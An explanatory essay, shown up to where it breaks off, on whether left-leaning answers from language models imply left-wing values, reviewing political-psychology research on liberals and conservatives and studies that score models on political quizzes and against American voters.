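# Political Ideology in Large Language Models and the Psychology of Left and Right

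## What it means for a language model to have an ideology

Large language models, the computer programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting how a passage will continue. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have given these assistants political questionnaires. *POW* (2025), a study of the range of political views that models will express, summarizes earlier findings that most models lean left on economic questions and liberal on social ones. Much older research in political psychology holds that liberals and conservatives differ in the weight they give to general values such as tradition, authority and security, as well as in the policies they support.

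A model that gives left-wing answers may also show the values that psychologists associate with the left. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test that takes models through role-played political situations, states that calling a model left- or right-leaning implies that it displays the values of that side. Whether this implication holds depends on what an ideology is and on what kind of thing is giving the answers.

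### Labels, positions and values

Scholars use the word "ideology" in two main senses. In the critical sense, familiar from Marx and Engels, an ideology is a distorted picture of society that helps to keep some people in power over others. In the neutral sense, which is the one that matters for language models, a political ideology is a set of political positions and values that tend to go together. People usually summarise it as a point on a line from left to right.

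The distinction between left and right comes from revolutionary France, where supporters of the monarchy sat on the right of the assembly and its opponents on the left. Jost, Nosek and Gosling (2008), in *Ideology*, identify two core questions that divide the sides: whether to welcome or resist social change, and whether to accept or reject inequality. In American usage, which much of the research on language models follows, "liberal" means left-wing.

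Everyday talk about someone's ideology often doesn't distinguish between a label, a set of positions and a set of values. The label is the word a person chooses to describe themselves to a pollster, such as "liberal", "moderate" or "conservative". A stated position is an answer to a particular policy question, such as one about taxes or immigration. Ellis and Stimson (2009), in *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate*, call the label "symbolic" and the positions "operational". They separate the two because the same person can like the word "conservative" and also want the government to spend more on the poor. Models can show the same gap. A chat assistant may describe itself as politically neutral but give answers on rent control or abortion that don't match that label.

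Values are more general than either. Many of the tests discussed later draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, whereas an attitude concerns a specific action or object. He adds that people rank their values, and that the ranking guides what they do when two values conflict. For example, almost everyone approves of both safety and freedom, but people differ over which should give way when a government proposes a curfew. A value profile therefore describes how much weight a person gives each value relative to the others, so a respondent who says only that equality is important has revealed very little.

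A person's values do not fully determine their political positions. Two people who both put the welfare of the poor first may disagree about the minimum wage because one of them expects it to destroy jobs. People with quite different values can also reach the same position. For example, a hypothetical retired railwayman wants higher taxes on the rich, public ownership of the railways and a larger state pension. He scores well to the left on an economic quiz, but his reasons are about order. He says steady wages and a sure pension let people stay in the town where their parents lived, keep the church and the brass band going, and bring up children who respect their elders. On a values questionnaire, he ranks security, tradition and conformity at the top, and novelty and personal independence near the bottom. His views are consistent, but anyone who guessed his values from his tax policy would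 guess the opposite of what he holds.

### The economic and the social dimension

The railwayman is hard to place on a single left-right scale because political views often vary along two dimensions. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, distinguish an economic dimension, which covers redistribution and the government's role in the economy, from a cultural one, which covers matters such as sexual morality and immigration. Many political quizzes call the cultural dimension "social".

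*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses four broad types from earlier political science, based on the two dimensions. Conservatives are on the right on both dimensions and liberals are on the left on both. Libertarians combine right-wing economics with left-wing social views, and communitarians do the reverse. If the railwayman's views on marriage and immigration match his values, he is a communitarian. A single averaged score could place both him and a libertarian in the centre, even though they would disagree on most economic and social questions.

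Scholars disagree about whether the cultural and economic dimensions naturally line up. Jost and colleagues trace the left-right line to differences in people's need to reduce uncertainty and threat. On this account, a person who dislikes uncertainty will resist upheaval in both morals and the economic order. Malka and colleagues raise the possibility that the same person may instead want protection from the market as well as protection for tradition, so one need pushes them right on culture and left on economics. They also describe the view, common among political scientists, that the familiar combinations of views exist mainly because politicians bundle issues to build coalitions.

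A description of a language model as "left-leaning" needs to specify a dimension, such as social or economic issues, because the values that go with socially liberal views may not be the ones that go with support for redistribution.

### Constraint

Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how closely a person's views are connected. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines it as how well an observer who knows one of a person's views can predict the others. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes.

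This kind of constraint is "static", a pattern at one moment. Converse also described "dynamic" constraint, in which a change in one view forces a change in another. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) explains that this is harder to detect because a researcher has to shift opinion on one issue, using information that bears directly only on that issue, and then check whether opinions on other issues move too. A researcher could test a model in much the same way by training it towards a new position on one topic and checking whether its answers on other topics change.

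Converse thought that logic, psychology and society all help hold the packages of opinions together, with logic mattering least and society most. Logic rules out some combinations, since nobody can coherently want higher spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget all at once. Psychologically, a broad premise about justice or human nature can tie many specific opinions together. More often, a small number of people put a package together and everyone else receives it as a natural whole. Converse gave the example of the American temperance movement, which in his day looked like an obvious ally of the small-town Republican right. Some eighty years earlier, it had worked with the urban left for reasons that seemed just as good.

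Someone who adopts a package of opinions in this way learns "what goes with what" and may never learn why. This is especially plausible for language models, because they learn from text whose writers mostly held the packages already. A model could therefore reproduce the pattern of left-wing opinion very accurately without having a consistent ranking of values.

### How a model produces an answer

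A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next; the software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats this until the answer is complete. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in text such as books, news articles, computer code and forum posts, and it will continue a socialist pamphlet as readily as a conservative sermon. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusting its internal numbers so that the replies they prefer become more likely. Once the assistant is in use, further text can steer it. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company offering the service places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. An assigned role is an instruction to answer as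 a particular person, such as a Republican voter from Ohio. The default answer is the one a model gives with no assigned role and no information about the user.

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs because the software normally picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, although commercial services can vary even then, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by the AI company Thinking Machines. Researchers often choose zero to get repeatable results, but this can make a near tie look like a firm opinion. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 52 per cent and "disagree" 48 per cent, it will answer "agree" nearly every time at temperature zero.

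In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the underlying model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters, which post-training selects and refines. On their account, it is risky to attribute beliefs or values to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the character, just as readers discuss the values of a person in a novel. They are unsure how complete the account is, but it helps separate two questions that a single score would blur: what ideology the assistant character has, and what range of ideologies the underlying model can portray. Default answers to a questionnaire are evidence about the first. The model could portray both a convincing liberal and a convincing conservative even if those answers had no political leaning.

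Some researchers are cautious about applying the word "ideology" to models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) warns that no intention lies behind the political opinions a model expresses. Wachter and colleagues avoid speaking of models "having" an ideology and instead say that one is "represented in" them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology by its behaviour, as a relatively stable pattern in the positions it expresses, and makes no claim about inner belief. Political scientists take the same approach when they infer a legislator's ideology from a voting record.

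The definition is workable, and a model's values can be described similarly, as a stable pattern in what its answers put first. But inferring values from positions has less support with models than with people. People feel pressure to reconcile conflicting views, they belong to parties, and they dislike looking inconsistent in public. Aldahoul and colleagues note that models face none of these pressures, and that any consistency they show is a by-product of their training. The inference can fail even with people, as the railwayman shows, so with models it needs separate evidence.

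### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument from left-wing answers to left-wing values runs as follows:

1. Models have a stable leaning.
2. Psychologists have established a value profile for that leaning.
3. Tests made for people measure the same traits in models.
4. Models' scores on those tests fit the profile.

If these premises are all true, left-leaning models also show the left's values, in the behavioural sense. Any one premise could be false while the others hold, and different evidence would count against each.

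A model's answers can vary and still show a stable leaning, as long as the changes caused by wording, the order of the options or the apparent identity of the questioner are small compared with the model's average distance from the centre. A model does not have a stable leaning if it agrees with both a statement and its opposite, or if it leans left for one user and right for the next. An average can also mislead if it combines strongly left-wing answers on some topics with strongly right-wing answers on others. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model has no single underlying ideology, only different patterns of answers for different roles and instructions. On this view, a model could still have a leaning in its default answers, provided that their pattern is steady.

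The premise about psychology requires that the links between political leaning and values be sizeable, recur outside the United States, and hold for whichever dimension the model shows a leaning on. It would also be weakened if the measures of values already included political views. Malka and colleagues observe that the standard scales for authoritarianism and for preference for hierarchy contain cultural and economic content. An item asking whether the law should enforce religious rules on abortion is a question about both authority and policy, so some of its correlation with policy views comes from the wording.

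Using human tests on models assumes that a model's answers to the items are related in the same way as a person's. Wachter and colleagues caution that nobody designed these scales for machine-written text. It would count against this assumption if a model gave unrelated answers to statements that people tend to accept or reject together, or if it agreed with almost anything. It would be worse if the scores did not predict how the model behaves elsewhere, for instance when an employee asks it whether to defy an unreasonable boss.

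The last premise looks the easiest to check. A left-leaning model that gave great weight to obedience and tradition would count against it, and so would a model that rated every value highly, because a profile consists of the differences between ratings. Such a mismatch may mean that the model, like the railwayman, combines left-wing positions with conservative values, or that the scale measured something else, such as a tendency to agree. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about the scale. A good match is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned which values usually accompany which political positions can fill in a questionnaire as a liberal would, and then give advice in which those values play no part.

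## What psychology says about liberals and conservatives

Psychologists have tried to link political views to personality since at least 1950, when Theodor Adorno and colleagues published *The Authoritarian Personality*. Adorno's group thought that fascism appealed to rigid, deferential people, and wrote a questionnaire, the F scale, to identify them. The scale had serious technical flaws and researchers eventually replaced it, but the idea behind it survives as the "rigidity of the right" hypothesis, which holds that conservatism suits people who want certainty and order, while liberalism suits people who can do without them.

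Researchers have compared liberals and conservatives on thinking style, moral concerns, general values and attitudes to authority. They agree fairly well on the direction of most differences, but disagree about how large the differences are, whether economic views follow the same pattern as social ones, and how much the psychological questionnaires actually measure political views.

### The need for certainty

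The best-known summary of the early evidence is *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition* (Jost, Glaser and colleagues, 2003), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled results from 88 samples in 12 countries, with 22,818 cases in all. It tested the account already described, in which needs to reduce uncertainty and threat draw people to the right. These needs vary between people and with circumstances, so the account allows for people moving right in frightening times.

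The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity, treated as one category, correlated with conservatism at 0.34. The correlation was 0.26 for needs for order, structure and closure, and 0.18 for fear of threat and loss. Liberals scored higher on openness to experience, a personality trait that covers curiosity and a taste for novelty, which correlated with conservatism at −0.32. They also scored higher on tolerance of uncertainty (−0.27) and integrative complexity, the habit of seeing several sides of a question and connecting them (−0.20). The strongest correlations were for death anxiety (0.50) and instability of the social system (0.47), and the weakest was for self-esteem (−0.09).

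With a correlation of 0.26, someone who guessed a stranger's need for order and closure from their politics would do only slightly better than a coin toss. If both traits follow a bell curve, then out of 100 people whose need for order and closure is above the median, about 58 will be more conservative than the median person and 42 will be less conservative. At a correlation of 0.34 the split is 61 to 39, and at 0.18 it is 56 to 44.

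These traits are narrower than their names suggest. People who are intolerant of ambiguity find unclear situations threatening. One statement on Stanley Budner's 1962 scale for this trait is that an expert who can't give a definite answer probably doesn't know much. Need for closure is the desire to have an answer and keep it; one item on the standard scale reads "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Acosta and Kemmelmeier (2022), in *The Changing Association Between Political Ideology and Closed-Mindedness*, group these traits with dogmatism and rigidity as "closed-mindedness". They add that a high score is neither good nor bad in itself. Patients, for example, may prefer a surgeon who likes settled procedures.

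Jost later repeated the analysis with more data, covering 181 studies from 14 countries and about 134,000 participants, according to a summary by the NYU Center for Data Science. Conservatism again correlated with intolerance of ambiguity, dogmatism, rigidity, and needs for order and closure. Liberalism correlated with tolerance of uncertainty, integrative complexity, enjoyment of effortful thinking, and "cognitive reflection", the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it.

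### Uncertainty avoidance in people and in nations

In cross-cultural research, "uncertainty avoidance" usually describes nations, though in ordinary speech it is another name for these traits. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived the measure from surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. His index combines a country's average answers to three questions: whether employees should ever break company rules, how long they expect to stay with the firm, and how often they feel nervous at work. Greece and Portugal scored near the top, and Singapore and Denmark near the bottom.

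The three answers correlate when Hofstede compares countries but not when he compares individuals, since a nervous employee is hardly more likely than a calm colleague to insist on the rules. The index therefore has no meaning as a score for one person, and it cannot distinguish left from right within a country. Greece's high score, for example, does not show whether a Greek communist or a Greek monarchist copes better with ambiguity.

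Only the individual version of uncertainty avoidance, measured by scales of intolerance of ambiguity and need for closure, is part of the psychological profile of liberals and conservatives. A low score on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance questions is not evidence that a respondent has a liberal psychological profile.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues, starts from the observation that people condemn acts for different reasons. An act may hurt someone (care), cheat them (fairness), betray a group (loyalty), show disrespect to a superior or a tradition (authority), or degrade something that should stay clean or sacred (purity).

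The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures these concerns with 30 scored items. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to their judgments of right and wrong. For the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Each foundation gets a score from 0 to 30. The self-scoring version lists average scores for politically moderate Americans of 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. According to its guidance, liberals tend to score a little higher than these averages on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, while conservatives tend to show the opposite pattern.

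Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek established the pattern across four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). They asked people which considerations mattered morally, had them judge statements and scenarios, and asked how much money they would need to violate each foundation. In the last study, they counted words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Liberals consistently gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly.

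The gap between two groups of scores therefore distinguishes liberals from conservatives. A high care score alone is poor evidence that a respondent is liberal, since conservatives also score well on care. A respondent who strongly agrees with every item will have five high scores and no gap, and so will look like a conservative.

In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had used both the questionnaire and a question asking people to place themselves politically. They found that the associations between moral foundations and political orientation depend on whether that question concerns social or economic politics, and on how it labels the two ends of the scale. They also warn that the samples had similar origins. Because most of the earlier samples were American, Castilla-Estévez conducted a second meta-analysis,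 *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*.

The word "fairness" is also ambiguous. A socialist may mean that people should have similar incomes, while a shopkeeper may mean that those who work harder should earn more. In a revised 2023 questionnaire, Mohammad Atari and colleagues split the fairness foundation into equality and proportionality. The older version, which is still common, mixes the two, and this probably makes liberals and conservatives look more alike on fairness than they are.

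Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) gave the questionnaire to 2,212 Americans, asking some to answer for themselves and others to answer as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. Participants knew which way liberals and conservatives differ but exaggerated how much, for their own side as well as the other. A respondent who scores as an unusually pure liberal may therefore be reproducing the stereotype. This possibility is important when the respondent is a language model trained on a great deal of political commentary.

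### Basic values

Schwartz's theory, introduced above, covers more than morality. It arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Security, conformity and tradition, which make up conservation, sit opposite self-direction and stimulation, which make up openness to change. On the other axis, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one knows) sit opposite power and achievement. Hedonism lies between openness to change and achievement.

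Surveys usually measure the values with short portraits. One describes a person who thinks it important that everyone in the world be treated equally, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale. Because some people rate every portrait highly, researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual scores. A man who rates universalism 5.5 and averages 5 over all the portraits gets an adjusted score of 0.5. A woman who rates universalism 4 and averages 3 gets an adjusted score of 1, so universalism is a higher priority for her than for him despite her lower rating.

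Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov (2011), in *Basic Personal Values and the Meaning of Left-Right Political Orientations*, compared people's value priorities with where they placed themselves on a left-right scale. They used representative samples from 20 countries in the European Social Survey of 2002–03, and sorted the countries into liberal, traditional and post-communist groups. In the liberal and traditional countries, people who prioritized universalism and benevolence tended to place themselves on the left, and those who prioritized conformity and tradition on the right. In the liberal countries, values predicted orientation better than age, income, education and similar characteristics did. In the post-communist countries, values explained little of people's orientation.

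The values associated with the left therefore depend partly on a country's history. Where a communist party had governed for forty years, "left" could mean the old order, so a person who valued tradition might well choose the left. More recent work on European voters also shows that values and voting are more strongly linked in western Europe than in post-communist countries, and among better-educated voters than among less-educated ones. Converse would have expected the difference by education, since educated people are more likely to have learned which opinions go together.

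### Authority and hierarchy

Bob Altemeyer distinguished three parts of right-wing authoritarianism, which Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) set out in *AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarianism in language models. Authoritarian submission is a general willingness to accept what the authorities say and to do as they ask. Authoritarian aggression is harming other people in the belief that proper authority approves of it. Conventionalism is strong commitment to the traditional norms of one's society. A typical questionnaire item is a call for a dose of law and order instead of more civil rights.

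Altemeyer's standard authoritarianism scale has 30 items. In *Investigating Right Wing Authoritarianism With a Very Short Authoritarianism Scale*, Bizumic and Duckitt (2018) reduced it to six, two for each of its three parts. One item in each pair favours the authoritarian view and the other opposes it, so a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle. The short version correlated at 0.86 with the full one in an American sample.

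They also published averages for voters, which are rarer in this literature than correlations. On a scale from −4 to 4, people in Britain who intended to vote for the UK Independence Party (UKIP) averaged 0.67, Conservative voters 0.28, Labour voters −0.56 and Liberal Democrats −0.82. Scores varied widely within each party, with standard deviations of around 1.5, so many Labour voters were more authoritarian than many Conservatives. Even UKIP voters, the furthest to the right, averaged only slightly above the scale's neutral point of zero, which fell between the Labour and Conservative averages.

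Authoritarianism correlates more strongly with political self-description than any of the thinking styles do. Bizumic and Duckitt found that scores on their short authoritarianism scale correlated with conservatism at 0.40 in Britain, and at 0.44 and 0.58 in two American samples. The correlation for Altemeyer's full scale was 0.61 in the second American sample. With a correlation of 0.61, about 71 of 100 people more liberal than the median would also be below the median for authoritarianism.

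Social dominance orientation is the degree to which a person thinks it natural or desirable for some groups to be above others. One item on the scale reads "It's OK if some groups have more chance in life than others." American studies have usually found that social dominance orientation correlates moderately with conservatism. A person can score high on it and low on authoritarianism, or the reverse. For example, a property developer may have no respect for the church or the police and still believe that the strong should come out on top.

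John Duckitt proposes that the two attitudes develop along different paths. On both, personality and circumstances shape how a person sees the world, which in turn shapes a political attitude. On the first path, people who value conformity come to see the world as a dangerous place in which bad people threaten a decent way of life. They want security and order, and so develop authoritarian attitudes. On the second, tough-minded people come to see the world as a competitive jungle in which the strong win and the weak lose. They want power and superiority, and so come to favor social dominance. Danger in a society should therefore strengthen authoritarian attitudes, while inequality and competition should strengthen support for social dominance.

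The paths are partly linked. Bizumic and Duckitt found that authoritarianism and social dominance correlated at 0.29 in Britain and 0.40 among Anglo-Australian students. The account still predicts that low authoritarianism goes mainly with liberal views on social questions such as crime and sexual morality, and low social dominance mainly with left-wing views on redistribution. A respondent who is left-wing on both social and economic questions should therefore be low in both traits.

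Some steps in the theory are weaker than its diagram implies. Einwiller and colleagues cite Philipp Jugert and Duckitt's argument that believing the world is dangerous need not lead to a wish for order. A nihilist may think nothing can be done, and a revolutionary may welcome the disruption. Jeremy Clifton and Nicholas Kerry reported in 2023 that belief in a dangerous world explains little of the variation in political attitudes, and that other beliefs about the world explain more.

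A larger problem is the overlap in content that Malka and colleagues observed. The right-wing authoritarianism scale has the strongest link to politics, but it also has the most political content. Duckitt came to regard right-wing authoritarianism as a set of social attitudes that express a desire for collective security, rather than a fixed personality trait. The overlap with religion can be almost complete. Bizumic and Duckitt cite an analysis in which conventionalism and religious fundamentalism correlated at 0.99 after correction for measurement error.

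### The dispute over rigidity

Greenberg and Jonas, among the first critics of the 2003 meta-analysis, argued in *Psychological Motives and Political Orientation* that rigid attachment to any extreme doctrine, left or right, satisfies the need for certainty equally well. They pointed to the ideology and practice of communist states as evidence. If they are right, rigidity should be lowest in the political centre and high at both ends.

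Later critics asked which kind of conservatism was linked to rigidity. Psychologists who pooled 708 results from 187,612 people found a robust link between rigidity and social conservatism. The link with economic conservatism was small and inconsistent, and it was not statistically significant outside the United States. They also concluded that earlier estimates were too high because the samples were unrepresentative and included too many Americans, and because the questionnaires for rigidity and conservatism shared content.

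Ariel Malka and colleagues showed in 2014 how much the economic pattern depends on the country. Acosta and Kemmelmeier report that closed-minded people in post-communist countries tend to favour left-wing economic policies. People there were used to state provision, and free markets disrupted it. Politicians in those countries also often combine traditional morality with hostility to capitalism, so voters encounter the two views together.

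The link between conservatism and closed-mindedness has also changed over time. Acosta and Kemmelmeier analyzed 920 estimates from 341 samples collected between 1948 and 2019. In the United States, the correlation between social conservatism and self-reported closed-mindedness fell from about 0.25 to 0.15 over the period. For economic conservatism, their estimates fell from 0.17 to 0.09. They treat only the social decline as established, but the two trends did not differ significantly, so both correlations may have fallen. In 18 other countries, the correlation for social conservatism peaked at 0.34 in 1977 and had fallen to 0.08 by 2018, too small to distinguish from zero.

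Their explanation is that closed-minded people like whatever is familiar, and that liberal ideas have become more familiar. They add that conservative politicians increasingly campaign for change, as Newt Gingrich did with his "Contract with America" in the 1990s. Over the same years, the link between closed-mindedness and right-wing authoritarianism did not weaken, and outside the United States it rose from 0.12 in 1987 to 0.29 in 2017. The label "conservative" seems to have become a poorer guide to how a person thinks, while authoritarian attitudes are at least as good a guide as before.

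Almost all of this evidence is self-reported, and people who say they enjoy ambiguity may not behave that way. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tried to test behaviour in a way that all sides would accept. The team included researchers who had published in favour of each of three views: that the right is more rigid, that the sides are equally rigid, and that the extremes are more rigid than the centre. They listed 44 ways in which earlier work had measured rigidity and removed every one that any member considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a political belief when they see evidence about it.

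To make the test fair, the team then paired claims that suit the left with parallel claims that suit the right, such as that the economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. They also tested sources on 2,012 people to find organisations that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. In two studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 of a standard deviation. At that difference, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 times in 100. How extreme people were mattered slightly more than which side they were on, although the effect of extremism was also very small and was less consistent in the first study.

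These results undermine the inference from a self-described preference for order to a general inability to change one's mind. They do not show that the correlations from questionnaires are false, because updating a belief about governors is different from disliking uncertainty, and the team say that their conclusions apply only to the former. Rigidity was weakly associated with how conservative people said they were, in general and on social matters, but generally not with their attitudes on social and economic issues.

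The claim about threat has held up worst in laboratory tests. In 2008 Douglas Oxley and colleagues showed 46 Americans with strong political views alarming pictures, such as a large spider on a frightened person's face, and startled them with sudden noise. People who favoured policies such as higher defence spending and the death penalty sweated more at the pictures and blinked harder at the noise. The study became famous as evidence that ideology has biological roots. Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated it in 2020 with 202 participants, and ran related experiments on 352 more Americans and 81 Dutch people. They found no difference in these reactions between liberals and conservatives. *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) had already examined the broader objection that fear matters just as much on the left. The fears people report may still differ by party, but their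 bodily reactions are no longer good evidence for the claim about threat.

Whether researchers find authoritarianism on the left depends a good deal on which authorities their questionnaires mention. Conservatives are likely to agree with items about trusting the church and the police, but liberals might be more deferential if the items concerned obeying climate scientists or the leaders of a civil rights campaign. Bowes and colleagues cite research in which left-wing and right-wing attitudes both predicted authoritarianism, but towards different authorities. A scale from 2022 instead measures the wish to overthrow and punish the powerful, support for top-down censorship, and contempt for people with traditional values.

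Milton Rokeach had tried to solve the same problem in 1960 with a dogmatism scale meant to measure intolerance on either side. One item, which Einwiller and colleagues reproduce, states that it is sometimes necessary to restrict the freedom of certain political groups. A conservative thinking of communists could agree, and so could a socialist thinking of fascists. But Bowes and colleagues report the criticism that such scales contain a good deal of ideological content. A low score for right-wing authoritarianism therefore shows little deference to traditional authorities rather than a dislike of authority in general.

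### What a left-leaning respondent should score

The table lists the predictions that follow from these findings. Where a correlation is available, the number in brackets shows how many of every 100 people left of the political median should fall on the predicted side of the median for that scale. Chance would give 50. The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions. The correlations for separate thinking styles, openness and threat come from Jost and colleagues (2003) and are probably somewhat high. The American figures for 2019 come from Acosta and Kemmelmeier. All correlations are shown without their sign.

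Most studies of people relate these scales to the political label people choose for themselves. Researchers usually judge a language model's leaning by the positions it states, and the scales may be less closely linked to positions than to labels, as they were in the adversarial study. The predictions are also firmer for a respondent who is liberal on social questions than for one who is left-wing only on economics.

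| Scale | Prediction for a left-leaning respondent | Strength in people | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | Slightly above the moderate American averages of 20.2 and 20.5 out of 30 | Small difference, consistent direction | Conservatives also score high |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | Well below the moderate averages of 16.0, 16.5 and 12.6 | Larger difference than for care and fairness | Mostly American samples; varies between social and economic politics |
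| Universalism and benevolence | High relative to the respondent's other values | Clear in western Europe | Little relation in post-communist countries |
| Conformity and tradition | Low relative to the respondent's other values | Clear in western Europe | Little relation in post-communist countries |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | Low | Strong: 0.40 to 0.61 (63 to 71) | Items overlap with social policy and religion |
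| Social dominance orientation | Low, especially if left-wing on economics | Moderate | Items overlap with views on equality |
| Intolerance of ambiguity and dogmatism | Low | Modest: 0.34 (61) | Some items have political content |
| Need for order, structure and closure | Low | Modest: 0.26 (58) | Mainly a feature of social conservatism |
| Closed-mindedness overall, United States, 2019 | Low | Weak: 0.15 for social politics (55), 0.09 for economic politics (53) | Self-description only |
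| Openness to experience | High | Modest: 0.32 (60) | Self-description only |
| Fear of threat and loss | Low | Weak: 0.18 (56) | Bodily reactions to threat did not differ in replications |
| Changing political beliefs in response to evidence | Hardly any difference | Negligible (51) | American participants only |
| Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index | No prediction | None | Describes countries, not people |

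## Where models stand on political questionnaires

The simplest way to find out a model's stated positions is to give it a questionnaire with fixed options, such as "agree" and "disagree", and score its answers as a pollster would score a person's. Three groups published early results in 2023. Jochen Hartmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave pro-environmental and left-libertarian answers in every language they tested. Fabio Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in a political quiz as a Democrat, as a Republican and without a role. Its answers without a role were closer to those it gave as a Democrat. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared several models' answers to opinion polls with the American public's, and found that models trained on human ratings had moved towards the views of liberal, higher-income people. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*,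 notes that researchers have since found the same left-of-centre leaning in dozens of models and several countries.

### Three quizzes and 26 models

Much of this work uses the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with four possible answers and no neutral option. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). "Libertarian" here refers only to social views, so a socialist can also be a libertarian.

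Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models this quiz and two similar ones, SapplyValues and 8Values. Each model took each quiz ten times, each time in a new conversation. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models scored in the libertarian-left quarter. Their published scores average −3.7 on economics and −4.3 on social questions, well away from the centre but well short of the extremes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest from the centre, at −6.5 on economics and −7.8 on social questions. The one model outside the quarter, Cohere's Command R, had a social score of only 0.6, which typically varied by more than that between runs. Most models' scores varied less. Differences between models accounted for 88 to 96 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the quiz and the axis, and differences between runs accounted for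 the rest.

The economic result is solid, because models' economic scores on the Political Compass correlated above 0.9 with those on each of the other two quizzes, as they should if all three measure the same thing.

The social result is harder to interpret because it combines views on two subjects that don't always go together. Some statements concern traditional morality, such as whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. Others concern state power, such as whether a one-party state has advantages or whether only wrongdoers need to worry about surveillance. Someone who opposes both abortion and police surveillance could score near the middle, and so could someone who accepts both.

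SapplyValues scores cultural progressivism and attitudes to authority separately. Across the 26 models, the Political Compass social score correlated at −0.64 with progressivism, so models with more progressive views tended to score as more libertarian. Its correlation with the authority score was near zero, at 0.05. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for models, the Political Compass social axis reflects cultural values rather than attitudes to authority. On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 models scored as slightly authoritarian.

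This conclusion probably goes too far. Every model except Grok 4 had an authority score between −0.4 and 2.1 on a scale from −10 to 10, which is too little variation for a correlation to show much. The 8Values quiz also scores authority and culture separately, but there the Political Compass social score tracks both about equally. Using the averages in the audit, I calculate correlations of −0.82 with the 8Values score for liberty and −0.80 with its score for social progress. A low social score is therefore decent evidence that a model gives progressive answers on culture, but it can't establish that the model has the low deference to authority that psychologists find on the left.

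### Models beside American voters

The makers of a quiz decide where its centre lies, so a model can score left of centre without being to the left of the public. In the latest version of their study, Aldahoul and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with real voters. They took 46 questions on policies such as gun control, abortion and healthcare from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They told 43 models to pretend to be a US voter and to support or oppose each proposal. Most models gave similar answers when the researchers left out the instruction to pretend.

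The researchers placed models and survey respondents on one scale using principal components analysis, which finds the line along which respondents' answers differ most. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this line and strong Republicans about 4.2. Every model they scored fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o and three others were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat. The most conservative were two Claude models and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE, which were slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat but still to the left of the average woman in the survey. Some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused too often for a reliable score, so the result covers only models that answered enough questions.

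The same models looked more moderate in other roles. When they voted as members of Congress on 1,221 bills, most fell between the parties on the main left-right dimension, though they were liberal on a second dimension that roughly covers civil rights. When they decided 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices, most agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is the liberal one. Models may therefore give clearly left-wing answers only when there is a recognisable political cue.

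### What an average can hide

A respondent can score near the center by holding strong liberal views on some questions and strong conservative views on others. Aldahoul and colleagues try to detect this by measuring how inconsistent the answers are. They code each of the 46 answers as +1 if it is conservative and −1 if it is liberal, then calculate the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from the respondent's mean.

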